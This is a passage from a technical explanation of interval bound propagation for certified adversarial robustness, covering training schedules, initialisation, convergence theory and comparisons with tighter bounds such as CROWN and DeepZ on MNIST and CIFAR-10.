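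Only the last of the four losses is above log 2 (about 0.693). One interval bound therefore certifies the network at epsilon = 0.1 and the other does not, although the weights and predictions are the same. Even with elision, IBP certifies only half the radius within which the prediction stays correct.

With more classes, the trainer builds one row of weight differences for each class, and the row for the true class is zero. These rows depend on the label, so they differ between the images in a batch, but the change affects only the last layer. De Palma and colleagues write all of IBP in this form. The same merging would remove all the looseness from the eight rotations, because together they equal a single layer that leaves its input unchanged. Hidden layers generally can't be merged this way, because the ReLUs between them are not affine.

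Elision helps in training, but how much depends on the size of the network. Gowal and colleagues trained three networks on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.4, ten times for each setting. With the cross-entropy loss, elision lowered the small network's median verified error, the share of test images without a certificate, from 25.67% to 24.94%. This gain is well within the variation between runs, since the middle half of the runs with elision ranged from 23.10% to 26.63%. The large network's error barely changed, from 16.39% to 16.33%. With the softplus loss, the small network gained much more from elision, and its error fell from 30.09% to 26.21%.

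Gowal and colleagues suggest that larger networks can adapt their weights to make either bound tight. They used elision when measuring every network, including those trained without it. The figures therefore show how elision affects training, but give little evidence of how much it tightens the bound for a given network.

### Convolutions, batch normalisation and residual connections

A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, using the same weights at every position. It is an affine layer, so the same formulas apply. The centre goes through the ordinary convolution, and the radius through a convolution with the absolute values of the weights and no bias. *FullCert* (2024), which applies interval bounds to the training process as well as to predictions, also uses centres and radii for linear and convolutional layers.

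Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel of a layer, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Kaulen and colleagues' standard seven-layer network applies batch normalisation before every ReLU. In a trained network, the mean and standard deviation are constants, so batch normalisation is an affine operation on each channel. It multiplies the interval's radius by the absolute value of the learned scale divided by the standard deviation. Because it doesn't mix neurons, it doesn't itself loosen the bounds. During training, the mean and standard deviation vary with the batch, but one can compute them from the unperturbed images and treat them as constants when computing the bounds.

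A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. Two intervals are added by summing their lower bounds and summing their upper bounds, a rule that *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) states for matrices. The result is sound, but the rule ignores that both terms depend on the same input. If x lies between −1 and 1 and the block computes −x/2, the true sum is x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval addition gives the range from −1.5 to 1.5, which is three times as wide. Gowal and colleagues still trained a WideResNet, a wide residual network, with 1.8 million hidden units on reduced ImageNet images.

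### The cost of a training epoch

Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch, a full pass through the training data, for IBP, standard training, adversarial training and a method from Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), which computes a tighter bound from a convex relaxation of the network. They used their small MNIST network and a single Titan Xp graphics card.

| Training method | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
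| Standard | 1.5 seconds |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds |
| Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 8.5 seconds |
| Convex bound of Wong and colleagues | about 2 minutes |

IBP adds about two passes through the network, one for the centres and one for the radii, which take two seconds here. PGD adds seven seconds, one for each step, because every step needs a forward pass and a gradient. The convex bound takes about 34 times as long as IBP, even with random projections to reduce the computation. At these rates, the 100 epochs that Gowal and colleagues used for MNIST would take about six minutes with IBP and more than three hours with the convex bound. They could not scale the convex method to their large network.

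IBP training can require a lot of compute even though each epoch takes little, because it may need many epochs. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 of Google's tensor processing units. A run of 350 epochs with smaller batches reached a verified error of 71.70% at a radius of 8/255, compared with 67.96% for their best network.

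## The training objective and how it is made to converge

Interval bounds give a worst-case loss that a trainer can differentiate, but minimising that loss alone, starting from random weights, tends to fail. Gowal and colleagues therefore mix it with the ordinary loss, and change both the mixture and the radius as training proceeds. Their objective for one example is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y)$$

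where ℓ is the cross-entropy, z is the vector of ordinary logits and ẑ(ε) is the vector of worst-case logits at radius epsilon. The number κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the objective is the ordinary loss, and at κ = 0 it is the certified loss alone. When epsilon is zero the two terms are equal, so κ has no effect.

### One training step

For each batch of images, the trainer goes through these steps:

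1. Look up the current epsilon and κ in the schedule.
2. Pass the images through the network and compute the cross-entropy on the ordinary logits.
3. Pass a box with centre x and radius epsilon through the layers, up to the last hidden one.
4. Compute the lower bound m̲_i on the margin over each wrong class. Compute the certified loss from these bounds.
5. Add the two losses with weights κ and 1 − κ, and average over the batch.
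6. Differentiate this average with respect to the weights, through the ordinary pass and through the bounds, and update the weights.

The network with two hidden neurons from the previous section had an ordinary margin of 0.5 and, with elision, a margin bound of 0.1. The ordinary loss is therefore 0.474 and the worst-case loss is 0.644, so with κ = 1/2 the objective is 0.559.

The gradient through the bounds differs from an ordinary gradient by a term that shrinks weights. Before the ReLU, a first-layer neuron with weights w has the bounds w·x − ε‖w‖₁ and w·x + ε‖w‖₁, plus any bias. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the derivatives for a network with one hidden layer. Training raises the lower bound of a neuron that supports the true class by moving w in the direction x − ε·sign(w), and lowers the upper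 bound of one that supports the wrong class by moving w in the direction −x − ε·sign(w). The −ε·sign(w) term pulls every weight towards zero in both cases.

In the example, h₂ supports the true class and h₁ supports the other class. The table compares how fast the ordinary margin and the margin bound change with each first-layer weight at epsilon = 0.1.

| Weight | Current value | Slope of the ordinary margin | Slope of the margin bound |
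|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ into h₁ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| x₂ into h₁ | −1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| x₁ into h₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| x₂ into h₂ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The slopes in each pair differ by 0.1, and the difference always pushes the weight toward zero. In deeper layers, this push is stronger on weights whose input neurons have wide intervals.

The loss multiplies all these slopes by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin or its bound. This factor is 0.475 for the bound of 0.1 but 0.007 for a bound of 5, so images certified with a large bound hardly shrink the weights.

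### Why the full ball fails at the start

Standard weight initialisation keeps ordinary activations at a stable size. In a sum of n products with random signs, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the total grows only like √n, and weights of about 1/√n keep it steady. Interval widths depend on the absolute values of the weights, which cannot cancel, so the widths grow by a factor proportional to √n at each layer.

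Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, express this growth as a ratio between the expected widths of successive layers:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_k)}{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{k-1})} = \frac{n_k}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W_k|$$

Δ_k is the width of an interval in layer k before the ReLU, and n_k is the number of inputs to each neuron in that layer. The factor of one half appears because a ReLU removes half the width on average when the weights are symmetric around zero. For Xavier initialisation, a common default, the ratio is √n/4. The seven-layer network that Shi and colleagues trained has layers with 576, 1,152 and 32,768 inputs per neuron, which give ratios of 6.0, 8.5 and about 45. Three such layers, one of each size, would together widen an interval about 2,300 times, turning a pixel range of 16/255 into an interval about 144 wide.

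With intervals this wide, the margin bounds are far below zero for every image, and most of the gradient acts to narrow the intervals. Shrinking the weights narrows them, as does pushing the inputs to ReLUs below zero, because an inactive ReLU has the output interval [0, 0]. Either change, taken far enough, makes the network's output independent of its input.

Gowal and colleagues observed this kind of failure on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.4. Without a schedule for epsilon, none of their networks trained, and the best accuracy was 11.35%. A network that always predicts "1" gets exactly this score, because 1,135 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set are ones.

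### Schedules for epsilon and kappa

The remedy is to begin with ordinary training and enlarge the ball gradually, so that the network can narrow its intervals while they are still small enough to be informative. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues train for 100,000 steps. The first 5,000 are a warm-up with epsilon = 0 and κ = 1. The next 50,000 are a ramp, in which epsilon rises and κ falls linearly to their final values. Both stay fixed for the remaining 45,000 steps. On MNIST, the ramp takes 10,000 of the 60,000 steps.

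They tried final values of 0 and 1/2 for κ and kept whichever gave the better network. They report that 1/2 works well on all four of their datasets, and that lowering κ slowly gives higher standard accuracy. The ordinary loss still trains the network to predict correctly at x while the bounds are too loose to distinguish one class from another.

The final training radius may also exceed the radius used in testing. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained at a radius 10% larger, 8.8/255 for a test at 8/255. On MNIST, their best network for a test radius of 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the network trained at 0.4 was the best at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A certificate for a large ball also covers every smaller ball around the same image, so training at a larger radius allows for test images usually having smaller margins than training images. The larger radius also lowers standard accuracy somewhat.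 The network trained at 0.2 misclassified 1.06% of unperturbed digits, and the one trained at 0.4 misclassified 1.66%.

The choice of loss has a smaller but consistent effect compared with the epsilon schedule. Some earlier methods summed a softplus loss, log(1 + e^(−m̲_i)), over the margin bounds for the wrong classes. On MNIST at an epsilon of 0.4, without elision, replacing this with cross-entropy lowered the median verified error over ten runs from 30.09% to 25.67% for the small network, from 20.24% to 18.10% for the medium one and from 18.32% to 16.39% for the large one. For each network, the middle half of the cross-entropy errors lay entirely below the middle half of the softplus errors.

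One possible reason is that the two losses divide the gradient differently among the classes. If one margin bound is −5 and another is −1, cross-entropy gives the first about 55 times as much weight as the second, while softplus gives it only 1.4 times as much. Concentrating on the lowest bound makes sense because the image has no certificate until that bound is positive. Gowal and colleagues also claim an advantage over the hinge loss, which penalises each margin bound linearly below a threshold, but the figures in their ablation cover only softplus.

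### Getting by with a shorter ramp

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the long ramp only compensates for poor initial weights, and that better initial weights, with some help during the ramp, can replace hundreds of epochs.

Shi and colleagues initialise the weights so that the growth ratio is 1. For a layer with n inputs per neuron, they draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n. The mean absolute weight is then 2/n, and the growth ratio, which is n/2 times that, is 1 for any n. When n is 1,152, these weights are about 14 times smaller than those of Xavier initialisation with a normal distribution. A residual connection adds two intervals of about equal width, which doubles the width, so they halve the weights that follow it.

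Small weights also shrink the ordinary activations, which the network needs in the early epochs, when epsilon is tiny and training is close to standard training. Batch normalisation restores their scale, but it also rescales the intervals, which partly undoes the effect of the initialisation. Shi and colleagues measured the logarithm of the ratio of the interval width at the last layer to the width at the input. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with the standard initialisation and 11.56 with theirs. A few epochs later the values were 11.90 and 11.24, so most of the difference had disappeared.

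Shi and colleagues also found an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs. IBP training tends to make neurons inactive because an inactive neuron's output bounds have zero width, and ramping up the perturbation radius quickly makes the imbalance worse. A neuron that is inactive for every image is useless for classification and passes no gradient back, so it may stay inactive. Batch normalisation counteracts this by centring each neuron's values near zero, which leaves a more even mix of active and inactive neurons. Earlier networks used it in only some layers or not at all, but Shi and colleagues put it after every convolution and every hidden fully connected layer.

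Two extra penalties apply during the ramp. The first limits the average interval width Δ̄_k in each of the K hidden layers, compared with the width Δ̄_0 at the input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{tight} = \frac{1}{\tau K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tau - \frac{\bar\Delta_0}{\bar\Delta_k}\right)$$

The tolerance τ is at most 1. With τ = 0.5, a layer incurs a penalty only when its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as those at the input.

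The second penalty compares how much the active and inactive neurons in each layer contribute to the mean and variance of the layer's interval centres. It is positive when the ratio between the two groups' contributions is below τ or above 1/τ. The weight on both penalties is proportional to 1 − epsilon/epsilon_target, so it reaches zero when the ramp ends, and the final epochs minimise only the certified loss.

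Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with one epoch of warm-up, 80 epochs of increasing the radius and 79 at the full radius. They averaged the results over five runs and computed the certificates with IBP alone.

| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Both penalties | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 69.43% |
| After convolutions only | No | No | 69.21% |
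| After every layer | No | No | 67.01% |
| After every layer | Yes | No | 67.63% |
| After every layer | No | Yes | 66.34% |
| After every layer | Yes | Yes | 65.58% |

Full batch normalisation gives the largest single gain, about 2.4 points, nearly all of it from normalising the hidden fully connected layer, which earlier networks had left unnormalised. The new initialisation doesn't help on its own and may do slight harm, but it gains 0.8 points when used with the penalties. This weakens the case that wide intervals at the start are the main obstacle, at least once batch normalisation and an 80-epoch ramp are used. But Kaiming initialisation, whose growth ratio is more than twice Xavier's, raised the error from 67.01% to 68.07%, as the theory predicts. Shi and colleagues add that their initialisation matters more in deeper networks.

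The full method's best run on CIFAR-10 reached a verified error of 65.03% after 160 epochs. Gowal and colleagues' network had an error of 68.44% by the same interval test after 3,200 epochs, and CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds during the ramp, reached 66.62% after 2,000. Shi and colleagues estimate that their training takes about 2.6 GPU-hours, compared with about 45 for the 3,200-epoch IBP schedule. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the method reached a verified error of 82.36% after 80 epochs, compared with the previous best of 84.14% after 800. Cutting the CIFAR-10 schedule further, to 70 epochs, raised the mean error to 68.81%.

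Once the ramp starts, Shi and colleagues minimise the certified loss and the penalties without a separate ordinary loss, so their objective has no κ. Raising epsilon from zero already moves training gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, and Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in related work came to regard the κ transition as unnecessary.

Kaulen and colleagues put κ back into their search for good settings, leaving its start and end values free. The search also covers the length of the ramp, the ratio of training radius to test radius, the weight of Shi and colleagues' penalties, an L1 penalty on the weights, and the number of warm-up epochs. It allows up to five warm-up epochs, where related work used at most one. All of these vary together as the search looks for the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. For most methods it found settings that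 beat the published ones on both measures. They attribute the balance between the two accuracies to complex interactions among several settings, so an experiment that varies only κ could easily misjudge its value.

### What the convergence theorem covers

These remedies are supported by experiments, and for some years nobody had proved that IBP training converges. Wang and colleagues gave the first proof, for a two-class network with one hidden layer of M ReLUs and no biases. The first-layer weights start as independent standard normals, and the output weights are random signs divided by √M that stay fixed. Training uses the certified logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, and follows the gradient continuously instead of in steps.

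The theorem assumes that every input coordinate lies between epsilon and 1, with the inputs bounded away from zero, and that no point in one training example's ball is parallel to a point in another's. Multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies this network's output by the same number, so the network cannot give different labels to parallel inputs.

If epsilon is small enough and the hidden layer wide enough, then with high probability training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training example. The certified loss L̄, summed over the examples, falls exponentially with time t:

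$$\bar L(t) \le \bar L(0)\,e^{2\bar L(0)}\,e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}$$

The rate λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix averaged over random initial weights. Each entry of the matrix measures how much a weight change that raises one example's margin bound also raises another's. Once the summed loss is below log 2, every margin bound is positive.

The inequality holds only while the weights stay close to their initial values. In ordinary training, a wider network always helps because each neuron has to move less, and the time before the weights move too far grows like √M. In IBP training, the initial loss also contains a term proportional to epsilon·√M, because every extra neuron adds interval width. The time needed to remove this loss therefore also grows like √M, so extra width can make the available time long enough only if epsilon is below a limit that does not depend on M.

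That limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^2.5, where d is the number of input coordinates, and it shrinks further as the number of training examples grows. For MNIST's 784 pixels, d^2.5 is about 17 million. Wang and colleagues leave the constants unspecified, so the theorem gives no numerical radius, but it very probably excludes the radii that people use in practice. It also doesn't cover deeper networks or a changing epsilon, and it concerns only the training set, so a network could be certified on every training image but on few test images.

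The evidence that training fails above the limit is experimental, since the theorem does not prove it. Wang and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart, keeping epsilon fixed. At an epsilon of 0.04, the training error remained far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger values it approached 50%, the error rate of random guessing. With the schedule, Gowal and colleagues were able to train on all ten digits at an epsilon of 0.4, and the theorem does not explain why this worked.

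### How the network adapts to the bound

Successful training changes the network so that interval arithmetic becomes a fairly accurate test. Gowal and colleagues illustrated this with a small network trained on 13 points in the plane. They densely sampled the ball around one point to find the outputs the network could actually produce, and compared these with the box computed by interval arithmetic. The box was much too large at first and tightened as training progressed.

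The table compares the image classifiers' verified error from IBP alone with the verified error from the much slower exact solver. The solver counts undecided images as errors, so agreement with it does not prove that IBP's figure is close to the true error. The table therefore also gives the error under PGD, which is a lower bound on the true error.

| Data and radius | Error under PGD | Verified error, solver | Verified error, IBP alone |
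|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the solver certifies only 48 more of the 10,000 test images than IBP. The true worst-case error is at least 65.23%, so IBP overstates it by at most 3.2 points. At 2/255, the solver certifies 590 more images than IBP, which overstates the error by between 5.9 and 10.8 points. The bound's effect on the weights during training is proportional to epsilon, which probably explains why the bound is looser for the network trained at the smaller radius.

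Shi and colleagues, citing the developers of CROWN-IBP, note that training for the 8/255 network also included some adversarial training with PGD, so the close agreement may not be due to the interval loss alone. Adversarial training is unlikely to explain the agreement, though, since interval bounds certified none of the test images for the PGD-trained MNIST network described earlier.

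## Why loose intervals train better than tight bounds, and what they cost

Since 2017, researchers have trained networks with several bounds tighter than interval arithmetic, but these networks usually had lower certified accuracy than those trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). This is surprising because a tighter bound gives a certified loss closer to the exact worst-case loss, and the network should need less adapting before the bound can certify it.

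### How the tighter bounds treat a ReLU

IBP keeps only an interval for each neuron, while linear bounds keep each neuron between two linear functions of the previous layer. To bound a margin, the trainer writes it in terms of the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron with its lower function if its coefficient is positive and its upper function if the coefficient is negative. Repeating this back to the input gives a linear function of x', whose minimum over the ball has the same closed form as for the linear classifier. Affine layers and stable ReLUs cause no error, so linear bounds differ in how they treat unstable ReLUs.

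Let a be the input of an unstable ReLU, with a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero. The lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on this range is λ(a − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

Wong and Kolter arrived at this line in 2017 through linear programming. They replaced each unstable ReLU with the triangle between this line and the ReLU, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Solving it for every training image would take too long, so they used a feasible solution of the dual program that a single backward pass can compute. Any feasible dual solution gives a valid lower bound on the margin. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, treat this bound as equivalent to DeepZ, which represents the reachable values as a zonotope (a polytope symmetric about its centre). DeepZ's lower line is λa, parallel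 to the upper one.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained with hybrid zonotopes in 2018. In the hBox variant, an unstable ReLU gets the interval from 0 to u, as in IBP, but affine layers and stable ReLUs keep their exact linear relation to earlier neurons.

CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, uses λ(a − l) as the upper line. Its lower line is 0 if −l is at least u and a otherwise, which gives the smaller area between the lines. CROWN computes l and u for every hidden neuron with a separate backward substitution for each layer, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes l and u from IBP and uses CROWN only for the final margins.

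The neuron h₁ in the earlier two-neuron example has an input between −0.1 and 0.3, so λ is 0.75.

| Bound | Lower bound on h₁ | Upper bound on h₁ | Area between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP and hBox | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| DeepZ, Wong and Kolter | 0.75a | 0.75a + 0.075 | 0.03 |
| CROWN and CROWN-IBP | a | 0.75a + 0.075 | 0.02 |

The margin in that example was h₂ − h₁ − 0.3. Substituting the sloping upper bound for h₁ gives 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.375, whose minimum over the ball is 0.25. The exact minimum is 0.3, and the best interval bound was 0.1. The sloping bound certifies this input up to an epsilon of 0.183, compared with 0.125 for intervals and 0.25 for an exact verifier. hBox does not improve on the interval bound here, because it still replaces h₁ with 0.3.

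In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang bounded the margin through its gradient, for networks with one hidden layer. Within the ball, the margin cannot change by more than epsilon times the largest L1 norm of its gradient. The gradient depends on the ReLUs only through their slopes, each of which is 0 or 1. Allowing every combination of slopes gives a valid bound, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. They replaced the products of unknown slopes and signs with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, which makes the problem convex. Jovanović and colleagues leave semidefinite bounds out of their comparison because these only work on smaller networks.

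### Tighter bounds, lower certified accuracy

Jovanović and colleagues measured the tightness of each bound on a normally trained MNIST network. They plotted the share of images the bound could certify at each radius and took the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each bound and certified them with the same bound, at an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Bound | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
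|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

CROWN-IBP here means training on the CROWN-IBP bound alone. The original method gradually shifts from the CROWN-IBP loss to the IBP loss, and often does better than IBP. Across six combinations of dataset and network, only one tighter bound beat IBP, by 0.7 points.

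hBox's lower certified accuracy compared with IBP must come from training. For any fixed weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. The IBP-trained MNIST network would therefore have a certified accuracy of at least 86.8% under hBox, but training with hBox ended at weights that gave only 83.7%. Jovanović and colleagues state a general theorem that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse if the optimiser were perfect.

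### Discontinuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights. One is continuity, which means that small changes in the weights always cause small changes in the bound. They prove that the IBP and DeepZ bounds are continuous and give counterexamples for the other bounds.

Their example for CROWN is y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is the only weight and x lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum of y is 1 whenever w is at most 1. CROWN finds this minimum for w between −1 and 0. Once w exceeds 0, CROWN switches the ReLU's lower bound from 0 to x + w, and the bound on y drops from 1 to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so gradient ascent raises w and improves the bound slowly, although lowering w to 0 would restore the bound to 1 immediately. Interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum throughout. The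 hBox bound has similar jumps where a ReLU becomes stable and hBox replaces its interval with an exact linear relation.

Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound can be as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights shift by a distance δ along the gradient, each output bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ, and the sensitivity is the highest degree those polynomials can have. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, whose bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at every unstable ReLU, and u and l depend on δ, so the degree multiplies from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the formulas of Jovanović and colleagues give a degree of up to 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. A function of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent stops. These degrees are only upper limits, but measurements during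 training also showed that DeepZ was highly sensitive from early on.

Every tight bound in the table has at least one of the two defects, and IBP has neither. With only five bounds, this pattern is weak evidence. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the defects, for example by fixing CROWN's lower line, but the repairs usually made the bound looser or introduced other jumps. None of the modified bounds beat IBP.

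They came closer to isolating the effect of jumps with two loosened versions of IBP. Before each ReLU, one version widens the interval by a constant ω at each end. The other widens each end by a sawtooth amount between 0 and ω, which jumps F times per unit, so it is tighter but discontinuous. With ω = 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images, averaged over four runs. The sawtooth version certified 78.3% with F = 1, 68.0% with F = 100 and 11.3% with F = 1,000, which is about the accuracy of a constant classifier. Tightness is similar for every F, so the jumps appear to cause the decline. However, the sawtooth also multiplies the slope of each bound by 1 + ωF, or 2,001 in the last case, and gradients that large could prevent effective training even without jumps. With ω = 0.01, all versions ended within a percentage point of one another.

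### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are what hold the tight bounds back, removing them should reverse the ranking. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the weights θ with its average over random shifts of the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \xi)\big]$$

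The smoothed loss is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable unless the original loss grows extremely fast, and smoothing provably makes local optima shallower. On a small network, smoothing with σ = 10⁻⁶ left a poor local minimum of the CROWN loss in place, 5·10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5·10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

No one can compute the average exactly, so two methods approximate its gradient. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) needs no derivatives. It evaluates the loss at pairs of points θ + ξ and θ − ξ, then adds up the shifts ξ, weighting each by the difference between its two losses. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradient at a few shifted points, in practice two.

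The next table gives certified accuracy for a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the choice of training bound did not affect the test.

| Bound and gradient | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, ordinary | 91.23% | 77.23% | 37.69% | 25.72% |
| CROWN, ordinary | 90.04% | 66.69% | 36.72% | 22.97% |
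| IBP, PGPE | 87.02% | 74.00% | 34.09% | 21.75% |
| CROWN, PGPE | 91.53% | 74.28% | 38.95% | 22.19% |

IBP beats CROWN in all four columns with ordinary gradients, but PGPE reverses the order in every column, as the explanation predicts. IBP also does worse with PGPE than with ordinary gradients, probably because 128 pairs of shifts cover only 128 directions among thousands of weights. At the two larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients is the best of the four combinations.

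RGS did better at small radii, and certified 91.88% on MNIST at 0.1 and 41.14% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 when combined with CROWN. Its success is harder to attribute to removing jumps, because jumps contribute nothing to an average of gradients. In the one-weight example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound falls at a rate of about 3.5 at w = 0, because it includes the drop from 1 to 0. The average of the gradients on either side is +0.5, which has the opposite sign. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous. The gains from RGS may instead come from averaging over local optima or from training with noise.

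Balauca and colleagues also tested a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP certified 45.36%, CROWN with ordinary gradients 53.16%, and CROWN with RGS 54.91%. Most of the improvement came from the tighter bound without any smoothing, so IBP's usual advantage over tighter bounds does not hold for this network and verifier. They argue that tightness matters more in deeper networks because interval errors grow with each layer.

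At 8/255, the same network certified 29.12% with IBP and 25.25% with CROWN and RGS. Starting CROWN training from the IBP-trained weights gave 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require stronger regularisation, meaning stronger pressure towards simple weights, than CROWN provides. They also say it is unknown whether discontinuity and sensitivity are the only causes. Their experiments support the optimisation account at small radii, but at large radii intervals seem to provide a benefit that a smoother loss does not.

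Compute limits how large a network this approach can train. For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN with RGS takes 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 over the 160 epochs, while IBP takes one hour in total on the same kind of card. PGPE would take an estimated 48 GPU-hours per epoch. RGS only doubles the compute CROWN needs, but CROWN alone already needs too much for the standard seven-layer network. That network has 17.2 million weights and certified 55.99% with plain IBP, only about one point more than a 281,000-weight network trained using CROWN with RGS.

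### What interval training does to the weights

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked what kind of network IBP training produces. They define propagation tightness, τ, as the width of the smallest box that contains the network's outputs, divided by the width of the box IBP computes. τ is 1 when IBP is exact and near 0 when IBP is very loose. The eight rotations in the earlier example have a tightness of 1/16.

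For a linear network with two layers and no ReLUs, both widths have simple formulas. Taking the ratio separately for each output,

$$\tau = \frac{|W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon}{|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon}$$

where ε is the vector of input radii. The numerator multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative products can cancel. The denominator takes absolute values first and allows no cancellation. The two agree for every input box exactly when no cancellation ever occurs: for each pair of an input and an output, the paths through the hidden neurons must all have positive products or all have negative ones, apart from zeros.

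This condition severely restricts what the network can compute. For example, a two-layer linear network with no zero weights cannot output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with exact intervals. Without cancellation, the sign of each input's effect on each output is the product of the signs of the two weights that connect them through any one hidden neuron. Multiplying the four effects together uses each weight's sign twice, so the product must be positive. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have three positive effects and one negative, which gives a negative product. In general, for d inputs and d outputs, one can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

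Random weights are far from this condition. In a two-layer linear network with Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected widths is about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for n = 500. This ratio falls at least exponentially with depth. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues rescales the weights to keep the intervals from growing, but rescaling changes both widths by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged.

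Mao and colleagues also prove that, when training a linear network, a small gradient step that reduces the gap between the certified and ordinary losses does not lower τ. The theorem assumes that tightness is the same for every input and output, and that the weights affect the IBP widths sufficiently more strongly than the exact widths. These assumptions may not hold in a real network, so the measurements matter more than the theorem.

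For ReLU networks, they measure tightness in the limit of a very small ball, where no ReLU changes state. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value for epsilon up to 0.05. The table shows their results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. SABR, a mixed method, applies interval bounds to a smaller box inside the ball.

| Training and radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
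|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP training at 8/255 produces a network on which intervals are almost exact, at least for very small balls. This partly explains why intervals train better than tighter bounds. Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness mainly on networks trained without any bound, where intervals are very loose. A bound that is looser on those networks need not be looser on a network trained with IBP.

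At each radius, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises, and at 2/255 certified accuracy is also lower with IBP than with SABR. Differences between methods could have other causes, so Mao and colleagues also varied the size of SABR's inner box while keeping the radius fixed. Shrinking the box lowered tightness and raised both standard and certified accuracy, until the box was 0.4 times the full radius and tightness dropped below 0.5. Below that size, the network became too hard to certify. Some tightness therefore helps certification, but at small radii IBP enforces much more than a strong verifier needs.

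Width and depth have different effects on how well a network fits its training data under IBP. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at a radius of 2/255 and measured this fit by certified accuracy on the training images. Accuracy peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks can represent more functions. Widening the seven-layer network, up to 16 times its original width, kept raising accuracy, but by less each time.

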